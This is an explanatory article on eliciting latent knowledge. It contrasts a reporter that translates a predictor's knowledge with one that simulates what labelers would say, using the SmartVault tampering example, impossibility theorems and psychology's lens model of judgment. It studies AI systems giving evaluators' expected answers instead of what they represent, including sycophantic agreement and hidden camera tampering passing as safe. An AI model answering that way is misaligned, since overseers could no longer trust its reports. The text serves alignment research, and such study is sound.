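# Telling whether a learned reporter models its labelers or the world

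## Two reporters that fit the same labels

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that its developers cannot check. Developers usually teach a system to answer questions by collecting labels, which are answers that people, called labelers, believe are right. A training algorithm then adjusts the system until its answers match the labels. The system can match a wrong label only by reproducing the labeler's error, and when it matches a correct one, the match doesn't show whether the system has learned the fact or the labeler's opinion of it.

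*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit AI safety research group, is the best-known statement of the problem. It describes a hypothetical SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators, so an AI system does. The system contains a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences, scores the predicted videos by how good they look to people, and carries out the sequence with the best score.

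Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One may produce a reassuring video by keeping the robber out, another by swapping the diamond for a fake or feeding the camera a false picture. A person who sees only the video cannot tell which has happened. But if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber has taken the real one, its computation must take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

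Labelers can supply training data for the reporter only in easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault, people can follow everything it does from the video and the actions, and any tampering is crude enough to be obvious. In the hard cases, a stronger system carries out plans that would fool the labelers, so nobody can label those cases reliably. The developers train the reporter on the easy cases and hope it will also answer correctly in the hard ones.

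### How each reporter reaches its answer

To see how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the labeler reason with a Bayes net. This is a diagram in which nodes represent variables and arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, together with probabilities for each node's values given the nodes that point to it. The report concedes that real neural networks are messier, but argues that a sound training method should not fail just because a predictor happens to work in this simple way.

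The predictor's net has one node each for the actions, the part of the video before them, and the part after them. Other nodes in between represent whatever else the predictor keeps track of, from the presence of the diamond to the voltage on a wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the earlier part of the video and the actions at their actual values, computes the probability of every combination of the remaining values, and reads off the later part of the video. The labeler's net contains the same videos and actions, with human concepts in between. A labeler watches both parts of the video, looks at the actions, infers the likely values of the other nodes, and uses the relevant ones to answer the question.

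A direct translator starts from the state of the world that the predictor has inferred. It computes the value of each node in the labeler's net from the predictor's nodes, then answers as the labeler would if the labeler's nodes held those values. Suppose the labeler thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, inside a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The translator searches these points for the diamond and checks which of the labeler's three options covers its location. If the predictor's state puts the diamond in the pack, the translator answers that the diamond has left the room, whatever the video shows.

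A human simulator takes far less from the predictor: the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part. It feeds these into the labeler's net, runs the labeler's inference, and outputs the conclusion. Even if the predictor has inferred that a robber took the diamond, the human simulator does not use that result.

In an easy case, the labeler and the predictor both reach the correct conclusion. Both reporters then give the answer that matches the label, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The labels therefore do not favor the translator. They can favor the simulator, because a mistaken label raises the translator's loss but not the simulator's. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the two reporters tie even when every label is correct.

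The two reporters give different answers in hard cases. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a contest for solutions, compares two worlds that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator answers that the diamond is on its pedestal in both worlds, because its inputs are the same. The direct translator answers that the diamond is there in the first world and not in the second.

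The same problem arises without vaults or video. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learns from a human engineer's verdicts to predict whether computer code is correct. The engineer is always right about ordinary code, so predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict work equally well there. The two policies give different predictions when code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues base an impossibility theorem on ties like the one on ordinary code.

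### What "human simulator" does and does not mean

The bad reporter can be much more capable than its name suggests. The name suggests a machine that imitates human thinking, with its lapses and limited attention. That is one possibility, and an earlier post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, describes the danger in similar terms, as a model that learns to "predict how a human would answer questions".

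Christiano and colleagues show this by trying to repair the training data. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes the labels from inside knowledge. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is sound. A reporter that copied this observer would now get the label wrong, but one that checked all hundred vulnerabilities would get it right while still working entirely within the labeler's net. This reporter fails only when an attack lies outside human concepts, such as one that corrupts memory through an undiscovered physical property of transistors. For convenience, Christiano and colleagues still call it a human simulator, although no person reasons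 so thoroughly.

What defines the bad reporter, then, is where its answers come from: the evidence open to the labeler, interpreted through the labeler's understanding of the world. The post *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives an idealized version as a formula:

HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = *ω*))

Here *q* is the question, *ω* is what the labeler observes, *s* is a possible state of the world in the labeler's own model, and O(*s*) is what the labeler would observe in *s*. The labeler works out how probable each state is, given the observations, and uses those probabilities to answer *q*. The formula has no term for fatigue or carelessness. Even an ideal reasoner with these observations and this model of the world would report that the diamond is safe after a well enough hidden theft.

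Friedl and colleagues prefer the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator may not be a person. Another AI model or an automatic test can supply the labels, and a reporter can learn what that evaluator would accept. Neither name implies that the reporter wants to please or deceive. A reporter that relies on the labeler's evidence may be answering the question as well as it can.

### Brunswik's lens

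The lens model is a standard picture in psychology of how a person's judgment relates to a fact the person cannot observe. It comes from Egon Brunswik, who studied visual perception in the first half of the twentieth century. An observer cannot directly observe an object's size or distance and must infer them from signs such as the image on the retina. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the comparison with a lens to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, whose contribution later researchers often overlook.

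A visitor walks into a stranger's bedroom, sees books in alphabetical order and a neatly made bed, and decides that the occupant is conscientious. The occupant's actual conscientiousness is the criterion, the books and the bed are cues, and the visitor's conclusion is the judgment. Brunswik's diagram puts the cues in a column in the middle, like a lens seen from the side. Lines fan out from the criterion on the left to the cues, then converge on the judgment at the right. The lines on the left represent how well each cue indicates the criterion, and those on the right represent how heavily the judge relies on that cue. These can differ, since the visitor might base the judgment on the alphabetical books even if they reveal almost nothing about a person. Over many rooms, the correlation between judgments and criterion measures how well the visitor does. Lens-model researchers call this correlation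 achievement, and an equation devised in the 1960s splits it into parts.

*A room with a cue* (2002) reports two studies of this situation. Observers rated people's personalities after seeing only their offices or bedrooms. The researchers compared these ratings with ratings by the occupants and their peers, and with the physical features of the rooms. Independent observers formed similar impressions of the same room. This agreement is evidence about the right side of the lens, which is how observers use cues. Observers would also agree if they all relied on the same worthless cue, so agreement among labelers is weak evidence that their labels are true.

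Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, extended the lens model from perception to professional judgment in 1955. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes two studies by Hammond's students. In the first, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to Rorschach inkblots. The patients had also taken an IQ test, so Hammond could compare the estimates with a criterion, and the median correlation was 0.47. In the second, clinicians judged from psychological tests how patients had responded to surgical anesthesia. No measure of the outcome existed, so Hammond could examine only how far the judgments of a medic and a psychologist agreed. Research without a criterion later became the most common use of the lens model. Anyone who has labels for the SmartVault's hard cases but cannot look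 inside the vault also lacks a criterion.

The lens fits the labeling problem with little adjustment, and it also fits everyday AI training, where people rate chatbots' answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) treats such a rater as a judge who infers qualities like informativeness from what is visible in the text.

| Lens model | Visitor in a bedroom | SmartVault labeler | Rater of a chatbot's answer |
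|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The occupant's personality | Whether the diamond is in the room | Whether the answer is informative |
| Cues | Books, tidiness | Both parts of the video, the actions | Length, formatting, refusal language |
| Judgment | The visitor's impression | The label | The rating |

On this mapping, a human simulator is a learned version of the right side of the lens, which goes from cues to judgment. A researcher who knew exactly how a labeler turns cues into judgments would have a good description of the simulator's outputs and, if the truth were also known, could predict where the simulator will go wrong.

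The same researcher would have learned nothing about the direct translator. The analogy fails here because a judge in the lens model has only the cues, while a reporter can also read a predictor that may represent things the labeler never inferred. The predictor can do this without better data. In the SmartVault, the labeler sees everything that goes into the forecast, as well as the second part of the video, yet cannot work out what the actions do. Friedl and colleagues distinguish having more information from being able to infer more from the same information. Johann Galle had more information than other astronomers in 1846 because he pointed a telescope at Neptune, while they had to infer the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. A drone and its operator may receive the same laser measurements, but only the drone's software can turn them into shapes and distances.

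The analogy is also incomplete because researchers can record a model's internal states, whereas they can infer a person's use of cues only from that person's judgments. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a language model as two lenses in series, the first encoding the cues of a text in internal states and the second turning those states into an answer. Laubrock asked six openly available models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Simple classifiers fitted to the internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. The classifiers show that the internal states contain information about authorship, so what a model represents can differ from what it answers. They do not settle whether the model in any sense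 believes that information.

### Truth, honesty and agreement with the labeler

Friedl and colleagues define three separate standards for an answer to a question about some variable *Y*. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of *Y*. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the answerer's own model of the world, given what the answerer observes. It is an evaluation simulator's answer if it gives the evaluator's best guess, given what the evaluator observes.

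Friedl and colleagues show that a decision can be honest but false, using the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to call offside. The linesmen are right 99 percent of the time. When they err and the referee follows them, the decision is honest and false. Another referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores a correct call and disallows a good goal. His decision is also honest and false, but here the error comes from his own beliefs about the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide when the agent is capable enough and its observations settle the matter. To include the last standard, we can add an assessor who reviews matches from a single bad camera angle. A referee who learns to rule according to what the assessor will see may earn perfect marks while being neither honest nor right.

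Honesty is the hardest of the three to check because it depends on what the model represents. For the other two, researchers can compare answers with the truth where they know it, or ask labelers what they would have said. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what a model knows. They rely on clear cases, especially those where a model correctly predicts the observable effects of an event but answers that the event did not happen.

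A direct translator is honest relative to the predictor, but it is truthful only as far as the predictor is right. Suppose the camera shows a diamond and any labeler would call it safe. If the diamond is gone and the predictor represents the theft, the translator answers correctly and the simulator does not. If the predictor also misses the theft, both give the same false answer, though the translator has still accurately reported what the predictor represents. If the diamond is safe and the predictor mistakenly represents a theft, the simulator is right and the translator is wrong. Counting correct answers can therefore mislead even on disagreement cases, the test items where the truth differs from the labeler's expected answer, because these cases distinguish the two reporters only when the predictor is right.

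## When training on human labels produces a model of the labeler

When a direct translator and a human simulator fit correct labels equally well, the learning procedure determines which one training produces. Labeling mistakes can make the simulator fit the labels better, but only if a model can predict those mistakes.

### Which mistakes reward simulation

Suppose engineers label programs as correct or faulty, and the training set includes 1,000 programs that are faulty because they leak memory. A translator whose predictor represents the leaks calls all 1,000 faulty, while a simulator gives the label it expects from the engineers. How many training labels each reporter matches depends on which programs the engineers mislabel.

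| Engineers' mistakes on the 1,000 leaking programs | Labels the translator matches | Labels the simulator matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100, scattered at random | 900 | 900 |
| 100, of which 80 fall among the 100 longest programs | 900 | 960 |

When the mistakes are random, "faulty" is still the more likely label for each program, so the simulator also answers "faulty" and misses the same 100 labels. When the mistakes cluster in long programs, it matches more labels by answering "correct" for the longest 100 and "faulty" for the rest. The engineers' error rate on leaking programs is 10 percent in both cases, so the error rate alone doesn't show whether training on the labels favors simulation.

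Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy mistakes, which nobody can predict, from systematic ones. They call a mistake learnable when, given what the model observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely true answer. For a yes-or-no question whose answer the model can work out, this means labelers are wrong more than half the time on some group of cases the model can recognize.

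The threshold of one half applies when training scores each answer as right or wrong, but many training methods score probabilities instead. A model then loses less by giving the label "correct" a 10 percent chance than by ruling it out. If labelers err equally often on everything, a translator can adapt by being slightly less confident in every answer. But if their error rate varies from program to program, the model can gain by learning what misleads them, even on programs they usually label correctly.

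One model may be able to predict a labeling mistake that another cannot. The Arbital article *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a person called User2 who labels strawberries by pressing a button whenever she sees one on a pedestal. One day she slips on a banana peel on the control-room floor, hits the button by accident and labels a scarf as a strawberry. Nothing about the scarf explains this label, so a model without information about the floor has to treat it as noise. A model with more information, or a better understanding of people, can learn that peels make a button press more likely. As models improve, the same training set may therefore reward them more for simulating the labeler.

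Even correct labels can favor the simulator when the reporter has to reproduce a labeler's exact words. "The diamond is gone" and "someone has stolen the diamond" may both be true, but only one matches what the labeler wrote. A reader commenting on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that predicting the wording takes a fairly good understanding of how the labeler thinks. Christiano and colleagues count such arbitrary choices as imperfections in the data, and suggest a loss that penalizes only answers people are confident are wrong. The simulator and a reporter that models the world can score equally well only if the labels are correct and the scoring rule doesn't reward matching the labeler's habits.

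### Two theorems about capable agents

Friedl and colleagues state the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node, one for an agent's decisions and one for the score that its training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes the variable before deciding, and an arrow from a variable to the score means that the score depends on it.

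Their running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI can guess whether it was sunny. But the developers have no record of sunshine, so sunshine doesn't directly affect how they score its answers. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows calm. If the developers check answers against another weather station, a capable AI that has information about the fault stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements. But if they check against the jammed gauge, the best-scoring answer is "no wind", even when the AI has inferred a gale.

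In symbols, an answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if

Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible value *ŷ*

where *o* is what the agent observes and Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own causal model. The agent doesn't need to be sure. If it gives rain a probability of 40 percent, and sun and fog 30 percent each, "rain" is the honest answer.

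The evaluator's verdict is another node, *E*. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches *E* and 0 otherwise. An agent is "robustly capable" if it chooses the best-scoring policy under every distribution considered. A distribution is one way for the facts in the diagram to vary, such as weather reports from a hotter country.

Theorem 5.1 states that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. In the proof, answering *y* earns an expected score equal to the probability that the evaluator's verdict is *y*, so an optimal agent gives the most probable verdict. Where the mistake is learnable, that verdict is not the answer most likely to be true.

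This shows that the agent's answer is a poor guess at the truth, but not that it is a poor guess under the agent's own model. To show that, Friedl and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who proved that an agent that performs nearly optimally under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. The agent's own model therefore supports the true answer, even though the agent scores higher by giving the evaluator's answer.

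The theorem takes some of its conditions from Richens and Everitt. It holds for almost all environments, the best policy must change when the distribution changes, and the agent's answer must not affect anything else that its score depends on. The main idealization is that the agent is optimal. Real training stops early and uses limited data, so a model may never learn an error that is predictable but rare. The theorem gives no estimate of how close to optimal a model must be before it copies such an error.

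Mixed reporters are also possible. If training only makes an agent optimal on the training distributions, it doesn't determine how the agent answers elsewhere. In the example of the leaking programs, a reporter could translate honestly except on long programs and still match 960 labels. This reporter would be dishonest by the definition above, but much less dangerous than one that simulates the engineers on every question.

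Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes on the training distribution but would make some on a different one. In the example of the engineer and the subtle bugs, the training distribution is ordinary code and the different one is code with hidden faults. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

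The proof compares the goal of reporting what is most probably true with the goal of matching the evaluator's verdict. On the training distributions the evaluator is always right, so the same policies are optimal for both goals. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator therefore performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent strategy may return it. Under the outside distribution, that agent gives the evaluator's mistaken verdict even though its own model assigns the truth a higher probability.

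Economists already know ways to give people an incentive to be honest. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. As Friedl and colleagues point out, this works because the auctioneer actually hands over the object. A reporter gets no reward for an honest answer in a hard case, because nobody can check it, so honesty there has to carry over from its training.

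### What the theorems leave open

According to Theorem 5.2, training *may* produce a simulator. The theorem gives no probability, so it doesn't show that simulators are common. The result depends heavily on the formal definition of "indifferent", under which a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, its algorithm could return either one. Developers who have no reason to expect one capable agent over another therefore have no guarantee of honesty.

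Friedl and colleagues summarize the result as an impossibility for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior, which is somewhat broader than the proof supports. If developers score only behavior but use an architecture or optimizer that reliably produces translators, their strategy is not indifferent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Developers would still have to show that they had such an algorithm.

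The other option is to train on more than the model's behavior. If researchers could read a model's beliefs from its internal states, they could reward answers that agree with those beliefs, and a simulator would no longer earn the same score as an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest future work on feedback from interpretability methods, which analyze a network's internal computation. Such feedback would need to be accurate in the hard cases too, or the model might learn to score well on the measurement without answering honestly.

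Two further assumptions make the agent's task easier than it would be in practice. First, the human and the AI share the same variables, so an honest agent only has to report the value of *Y*, without translating it. Second, the evaluator reasons with a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only because it lacks information. Friedl and colleagues call this second assumption overly optimistic. Simulation is thus a risk even when translation is trivial and the evaluator has no false beliefs. But because the variables are shared, the theorems don't cover how hard translation is, and that difficulty may determine which reporter a real network learns.

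### What settles a tie

The inductive bias of a learning procedure is its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which neural networks fit simple functions earlier in training than complex ones. If that tendency determines which reporter training produces, the result depends on which reporter is simpler to build on top of the predictor.

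In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect the simulator. An AI may already need to predict people to do its main task, and a simulator can reuse that machinery. It then has to learn little more than where to find the labeler's likely answer. A translator may need new machinery to connect the predictor's internal variables with every word a question might contain, such as "diamond" or "room".

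Christiano and colleagues think the simulator could be simpler than the translator even if the reporter had to build its own model of the labeler. Their most precise example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid, and they explain the changing counts with a few familiar objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. A translator has to identify which pattern of cells makes up each object, while a simulator needs the counts, the people's list of objects and their rules for how the objects behave.

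With so few objects, the list of cell patterns is short, and translation could well be simpler than modeling the labelers. But if the predictor represents the world as quarks and the labelers ask about diamonds, a rule for finding diamonds among quarks might be far longer than a description of how people recognize a diamond on video. Christiano and colleagues are most worried about cases where the translation is more complex than the predictor itself.

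The opposing hope is that a reporter will naturally learn to answer honestly. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the reporter can read off that result instead of reproducing the labeler's inference. After about seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists among them expected smart enough models to generalize this way. Harris and colleagues argue more specifically that a language model trained on a great deal of text may already have the concepts that the labels are meant to convey, so the intended behavior could be the simplest fit even to flawed labels. As partial support, they cite weak-to-strong experiments, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels corrects some of the weaker model's errors.

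But text also teaches a model what people believe and where they tend to go wrong, so pretraining makes both reporters easier to learn. Harris and colleagues themselves expect systematic errors to persist when a simple but unwanted rule greatly reduces the loss, as with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. These arguments don't rest on measurements of how complex either reporter is in a trained network, so they give reasons to expect one or the other but don't establish how likely each is.

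A small experiment by Harris and colleagues shows what can happen when two behaviors earn the same average reward. They trained an open model with seven billion parameters to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the imagined evaluator was. In the basic version, the model had no information about the evaluator's suggestibility. Accepting a right answer earned at least 1 point, and rejecting one earned nothing.

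Harris and colleagues present this as a flawed reward that encourages agreement. If the draws were spread evenly, though, accepting a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it. A model that accepted everything would have scored as well as one that checked every sum. The rate of false agreement was 47.4 percent before training and averaged 47.9 percent afterward, over nine runs. The reward favored neither behavior, and the model kept the habit it started with. This is evidence about habits from earlier training rather than about which reporter is simpler, but developers who fine-tune an existing model face the same problem, because a reward that scores both behaviors equally won't remove any tendency the model already has to tell people what they expect to hear.

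### Label errors, inductive bias and the margin of error

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts more weight on errors in the labels. Arbital's entry traces the causes of a label from the strawberry farm to the pedestal, then to User2's eyes, her judgment and her finger on the button. A concept from late in this chain fits the labels better than an early one. "Whatever makes User2 press the button" covers real strawberries, convincing plastic ones and accidental presses when she slips on a banana peel, while "strawberry" covers only the first. The entry concludes that, for a sufficiently intelligent system, the best classifier of the labels will always involve User2.

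Forbidding the system to use its model of User2 might not help, because it could instead learn a very complicated "property of the strawberry" that amounts to a description of her psychology. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, adds that human raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". If so, a model can learn them easily, and doing so lowers the loss every time they recur. The Arbital entry suggests that current methods might still help. For example, developers might cap the complexity of the strawberry concept once the system has learned it well enough.

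Christiano and colleagues agree that any systematic error in the labels gives the simulator an advantage, but they give priority to inductive bias, because the simulator and the translator fit perfect labels equally well. They see many promising ways to remove or tolerate bad labels, and fewer ways to correct a bias toward the simulator. A training method that favored the translator when the labels were perfect would still favor it when a few were wrong. They call this tolerance the "margin of error", and argue that nobody can tell whether imperfect labels are a serious obstacle before knowing how large it is.

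As a simplified example of how such a margin might work, suppose that learning favors the reporter with the lower total of description length and loss, in bits. Suppose also that the translator's description is 500 bits shorter than the simulator's, and that each predictable labeling error adds 10 bits more to the translator's loss than to the simulator's. Fifty such errors cancel the translator's advantage. If one label in 1,000 contains a predictable error, a set of 10,000 labels has about 10 errors, and learning favors the translator. A set of 100,000 has about 100, and learning favors the simulator, so adding more labels of the same quality can make the outcome worse.

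Real networks don't follow this rule exactly, but the tolerable error rates that Christiano and colleagues give also depend on the number of training examples. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. If training takes a billion examples and even one error is too many, the rate has to be around one in a billion. Methods that learn from less data would allow a higher error rate, but they mustn't do so by making it easy for the reporter to reuse the predictor's model of people. Christiano and colleagues suspect that an honest reporter may need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where translation is complicated.

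They suggest that developers need not check every label with the same extreme care. If a few errors are enough to make training favor the simulator, those errors must have an unusually large effect on how the reporter answers questions where the two reporters disagree. Developers could search for those errors, then relabel or discard them. This requires having cases where the reporters disagree, and it depends on the errors being few, so it would do little about a bias that runs through thousands of labels.

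Christiano and colleagues describe the dispute with Yudkowsky as a difference over what to work on first. In practice, which problem comes first depends on the training set. Where raters share a recurring preference, such as a liking for agreement, every new batch of ratings repeats the error, and the repeated errors will probably outweigh even a strong inductive bias toward modeling the world. Inductive bias matters most for a small set of carefully checked labels on questions with clear answers.

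Whether training produces a model of the labeler also depends on the model's ability. Arbital describes an AI that understands strawberries during development but comes to understand User2's psychology only later. At first the strawberry concept is the best fit it can find, and User2's mistakes look like noise. Once it can predict those mistakes, a model of User2 fits the same labels better. A developer who finds an honest reporter in a weak model therefore can't assume that a stronger model trained on the same labels will be honest too.

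## Measuring how a labeler weights cues

Whether a model can predict a labeler's mistakes depends largely on how the labeler turns visible features into a label. Asking the labeler may not be enough to learn this. Dhami and Mumpower report that the clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests for Hammond's 1955 paper could not accurately state the weights they gave to different cues. In later studies, people were fairly good at recognizing their own set of weights in a list that included others.

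Psychologists therefore infer the weights from the judgments themselves. In the 1960s they called this policy capturing. Judgment analysis became a widely used synonym in the 1970s, although the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022) separates the two.

### From cases to weights

To learn how an engineer rates patches (small changes to a program's code), a developer first lists the cues the engineer might use. For example, in a study of how British judges decide on bail, Dhami and Ayton drew nine cues, including the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's community ties, from earlier research, legal guidelines, training, interviews with judges and observation of hearings. A cue missing from the list cannot receive a weight, so a careless list makes every later step unreliable.

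Next, the developer chooses the patches. Brunswik argued for representative design, in which the cues vary and occur together as they do in the judge's normal surroundings. But if well-explained patches usually pass their tests, a representative sample will contain few well-explained patches that fail, which makes it hard to tell which of the two cues the engineer relies on. The developer could invent patches in which the cues are unrelated, but the engineer may treat these odd patches differently from ordinary ones. Hammond and colleagues kept the natural pattern of cues when they asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 highways. They described each highway by ten cues, such as lane width, and took the values from official records and videotapes. Dhami and Mumpower note that few studies of judgment are this careful.

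The engineer then rates the patches, some of them twice, so the developer can see how much ratings of the same patch vary. In the bail study, 81 judges each decided 41 hypothetical cases, including seven duplicates and another seven that the researchers set aside to check the finished model. The developer should analyze each labeler separately, because if one engineer looks only at the tests and another only at the explanation, their average ratings will look like those of someone who uses both.

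A multiple regression finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the cues closest to the engineer's ratings. A second regression uses the same cues and patches but predicts the criterion, which here is how sound each patch really is. In the highway study, the criterion was the number of accidents per mile traveled, averaged over seven years.

Finding a criterion is often the hardest part. Some researchers use an expert's opinion when they have nothing better, but if the expert, such as a senior reviewer, is also swayed by polished explanations, comparing the engineer with that expert will make her look more accurate than she is.

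Finally, the developer tests the weights on patches left out of the fitting, because a regression always fits the data used to build it a little too well. Hammond fitted a model to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's judgments of 39 others. The median correlation between predictions and judgments was 0.85.

In 1964, Hammond and his colleagues took results like this to mean that clinicians combine cues in nearly the same way as a regression does. Hammond later called his emphasis on regression a "sin of commission", because the lens model doesn't require it. A weighted sum can predict judgments that a person reached in some other way, and researchers have also described people's judgments well with simple rules in which a single cue determines the judgment.

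Counting the cues a person uses is difficult. Dhami and Mumpower report that regression models of judges contain three cues on average, where a cue counts if its weight is statistically significant. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment*, objects that significance also depends on how many cues and cases the judge saw and on how well the whole equation fits. Suppose the engineer gives a minor cue a weight of 0.1 on a standardized scale. A test based on 400 patches will usually detect it, and a test based on 50 usually won't, even though the engineer uses the cue the same way both times. The estimated weights also vary from sample to sample.

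### The lens model equation

Hammond's 1955 paper compared the clinicians' weights with those that best predicted IQ, and found that some clinicians used invalid cues while others neglected valid ones. In 1964, Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published an equation that relates such differences to accuracy, and Ledyard Tucker simplified it the same year. His version is now standard:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

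- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- R_e is the correlation between the criterion and the best prediction of it from the cues. It measures how informative the listed cues are.
- R_s is the correlation between the judgments and the best prediction of them from the cues. It measures how closely a weighted sum reproduces what the judge does.
- G, the matching index, is the correlation between those two predictions.
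- C, the residual correlation, is the correlation between what the cues leave unexplained in the criterion and what they leave unexplained in the judgments.

The equation holds because regression residuals are uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with any weighted sum of the cues. If the judgments and the criterion are scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation equals their covariance, the average product of the two. Each is the sum of a prediction and a residual. Each side's prediction is a weighted sum of the cues, so its covariance with the other side's residual is zero. The correlation is therefore the covariance of the two predictions plus the covariance of the two residuals. The predictions have standard deviations of R_e and R_s and a correlation of G, so their covariance is G·R_e·R_s. The residuals have standard deviations of √(1−R_e²) and √(1−R_s²)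 and a correlation of C, so their covariance is C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²).

The equation holds for any set of judgments, whether or not the judge thinks in weighted sums. It requires only that both regressions use the same cues and cases.

Hammond, Hursch and Todd first used the equation to reanalyze a study by Grebstein, in which three groups of clinicians with different amounts of experience predicted the IQ scores of 30 patients from ten Rorschach cues. Grebstein had concluded that performance did not improve with experience. In the reanalysis, R_e was 0.79 and the groups did not differ in R_s or C, but G was higher in the more experienced groups, meaning that their weights were closer to the ones that best predicted IQ.

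### A labeler who likes polished explanations

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Three features of a patch matter. X1 is its test results, X2 is the polish of its written explanation, and X3 is a soundness property that the predictor represents but the engineer cannot see. The three are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The patch's true soundness and the engineer's label are

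Truth = 0.6·X1 + 0.6·X3 + noise (variance 0.28)

Label = 0.6·X1 + 0.5·X2 + independent noise (variance 0.39)

Each has a variance of 1. Polish has no bearing on whether a patch is sound, but the engineer gives almost as much weight to it as to the test results.

The best prediction of the truth from the two visible cues is 0.6·X1, so R_e is 0.60. The best prediction of the label is 0.6·X1 + 0.5·X2. Its variance is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, so R_s is √0.61 = 0.78. The two predictions share only the X1 term, so their covariance is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Dividing this by both standard deviations gives a G of 0.77. The noise in the labels is unrelated to the truth, so C is 0. Achievement is therefore 0.77 × 0.60 × 0.78 = 0.36. If soundness and labels both follow a bell curve, the engineer will give the sounder of two random patches the higher rating about 62 percent of the time.

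Most of the shortfall comes from what the engineer cannot see. If she ignored polish but her ratings stayed just as noisy, her achievement would rise to only 0.42. If she also rated without noise, it would reach 0.60, the highest possible using the two visible cues.

Two changes to the example show how much the numbers depend on the list of cues. In the first, the engineer has a hunch about X3 that she cannot explain, and the developer's list still contains only X1 and X2. Her label becomes 0.6·X1 + 0.5·X2 + 0.3·X3, with a noise variance of 0.30. In the second, the engineer labels as she did in the original example, but the developer can measure X3 and adds it to the list.

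| | Original example | Engineer has a hunch about X3 | Developer adds X3 to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_e | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| R_s | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| G | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Achievement | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The hunch makes the engineer much more accurate, but of the four terms R_e, R_s, G and C, only C rises. A positive C therefore suggests that the labeler knows something the listed cues and their weights leave out. This might be an unlisted cue or a nonlinear pattern, such as a test result that matters only in long patches.

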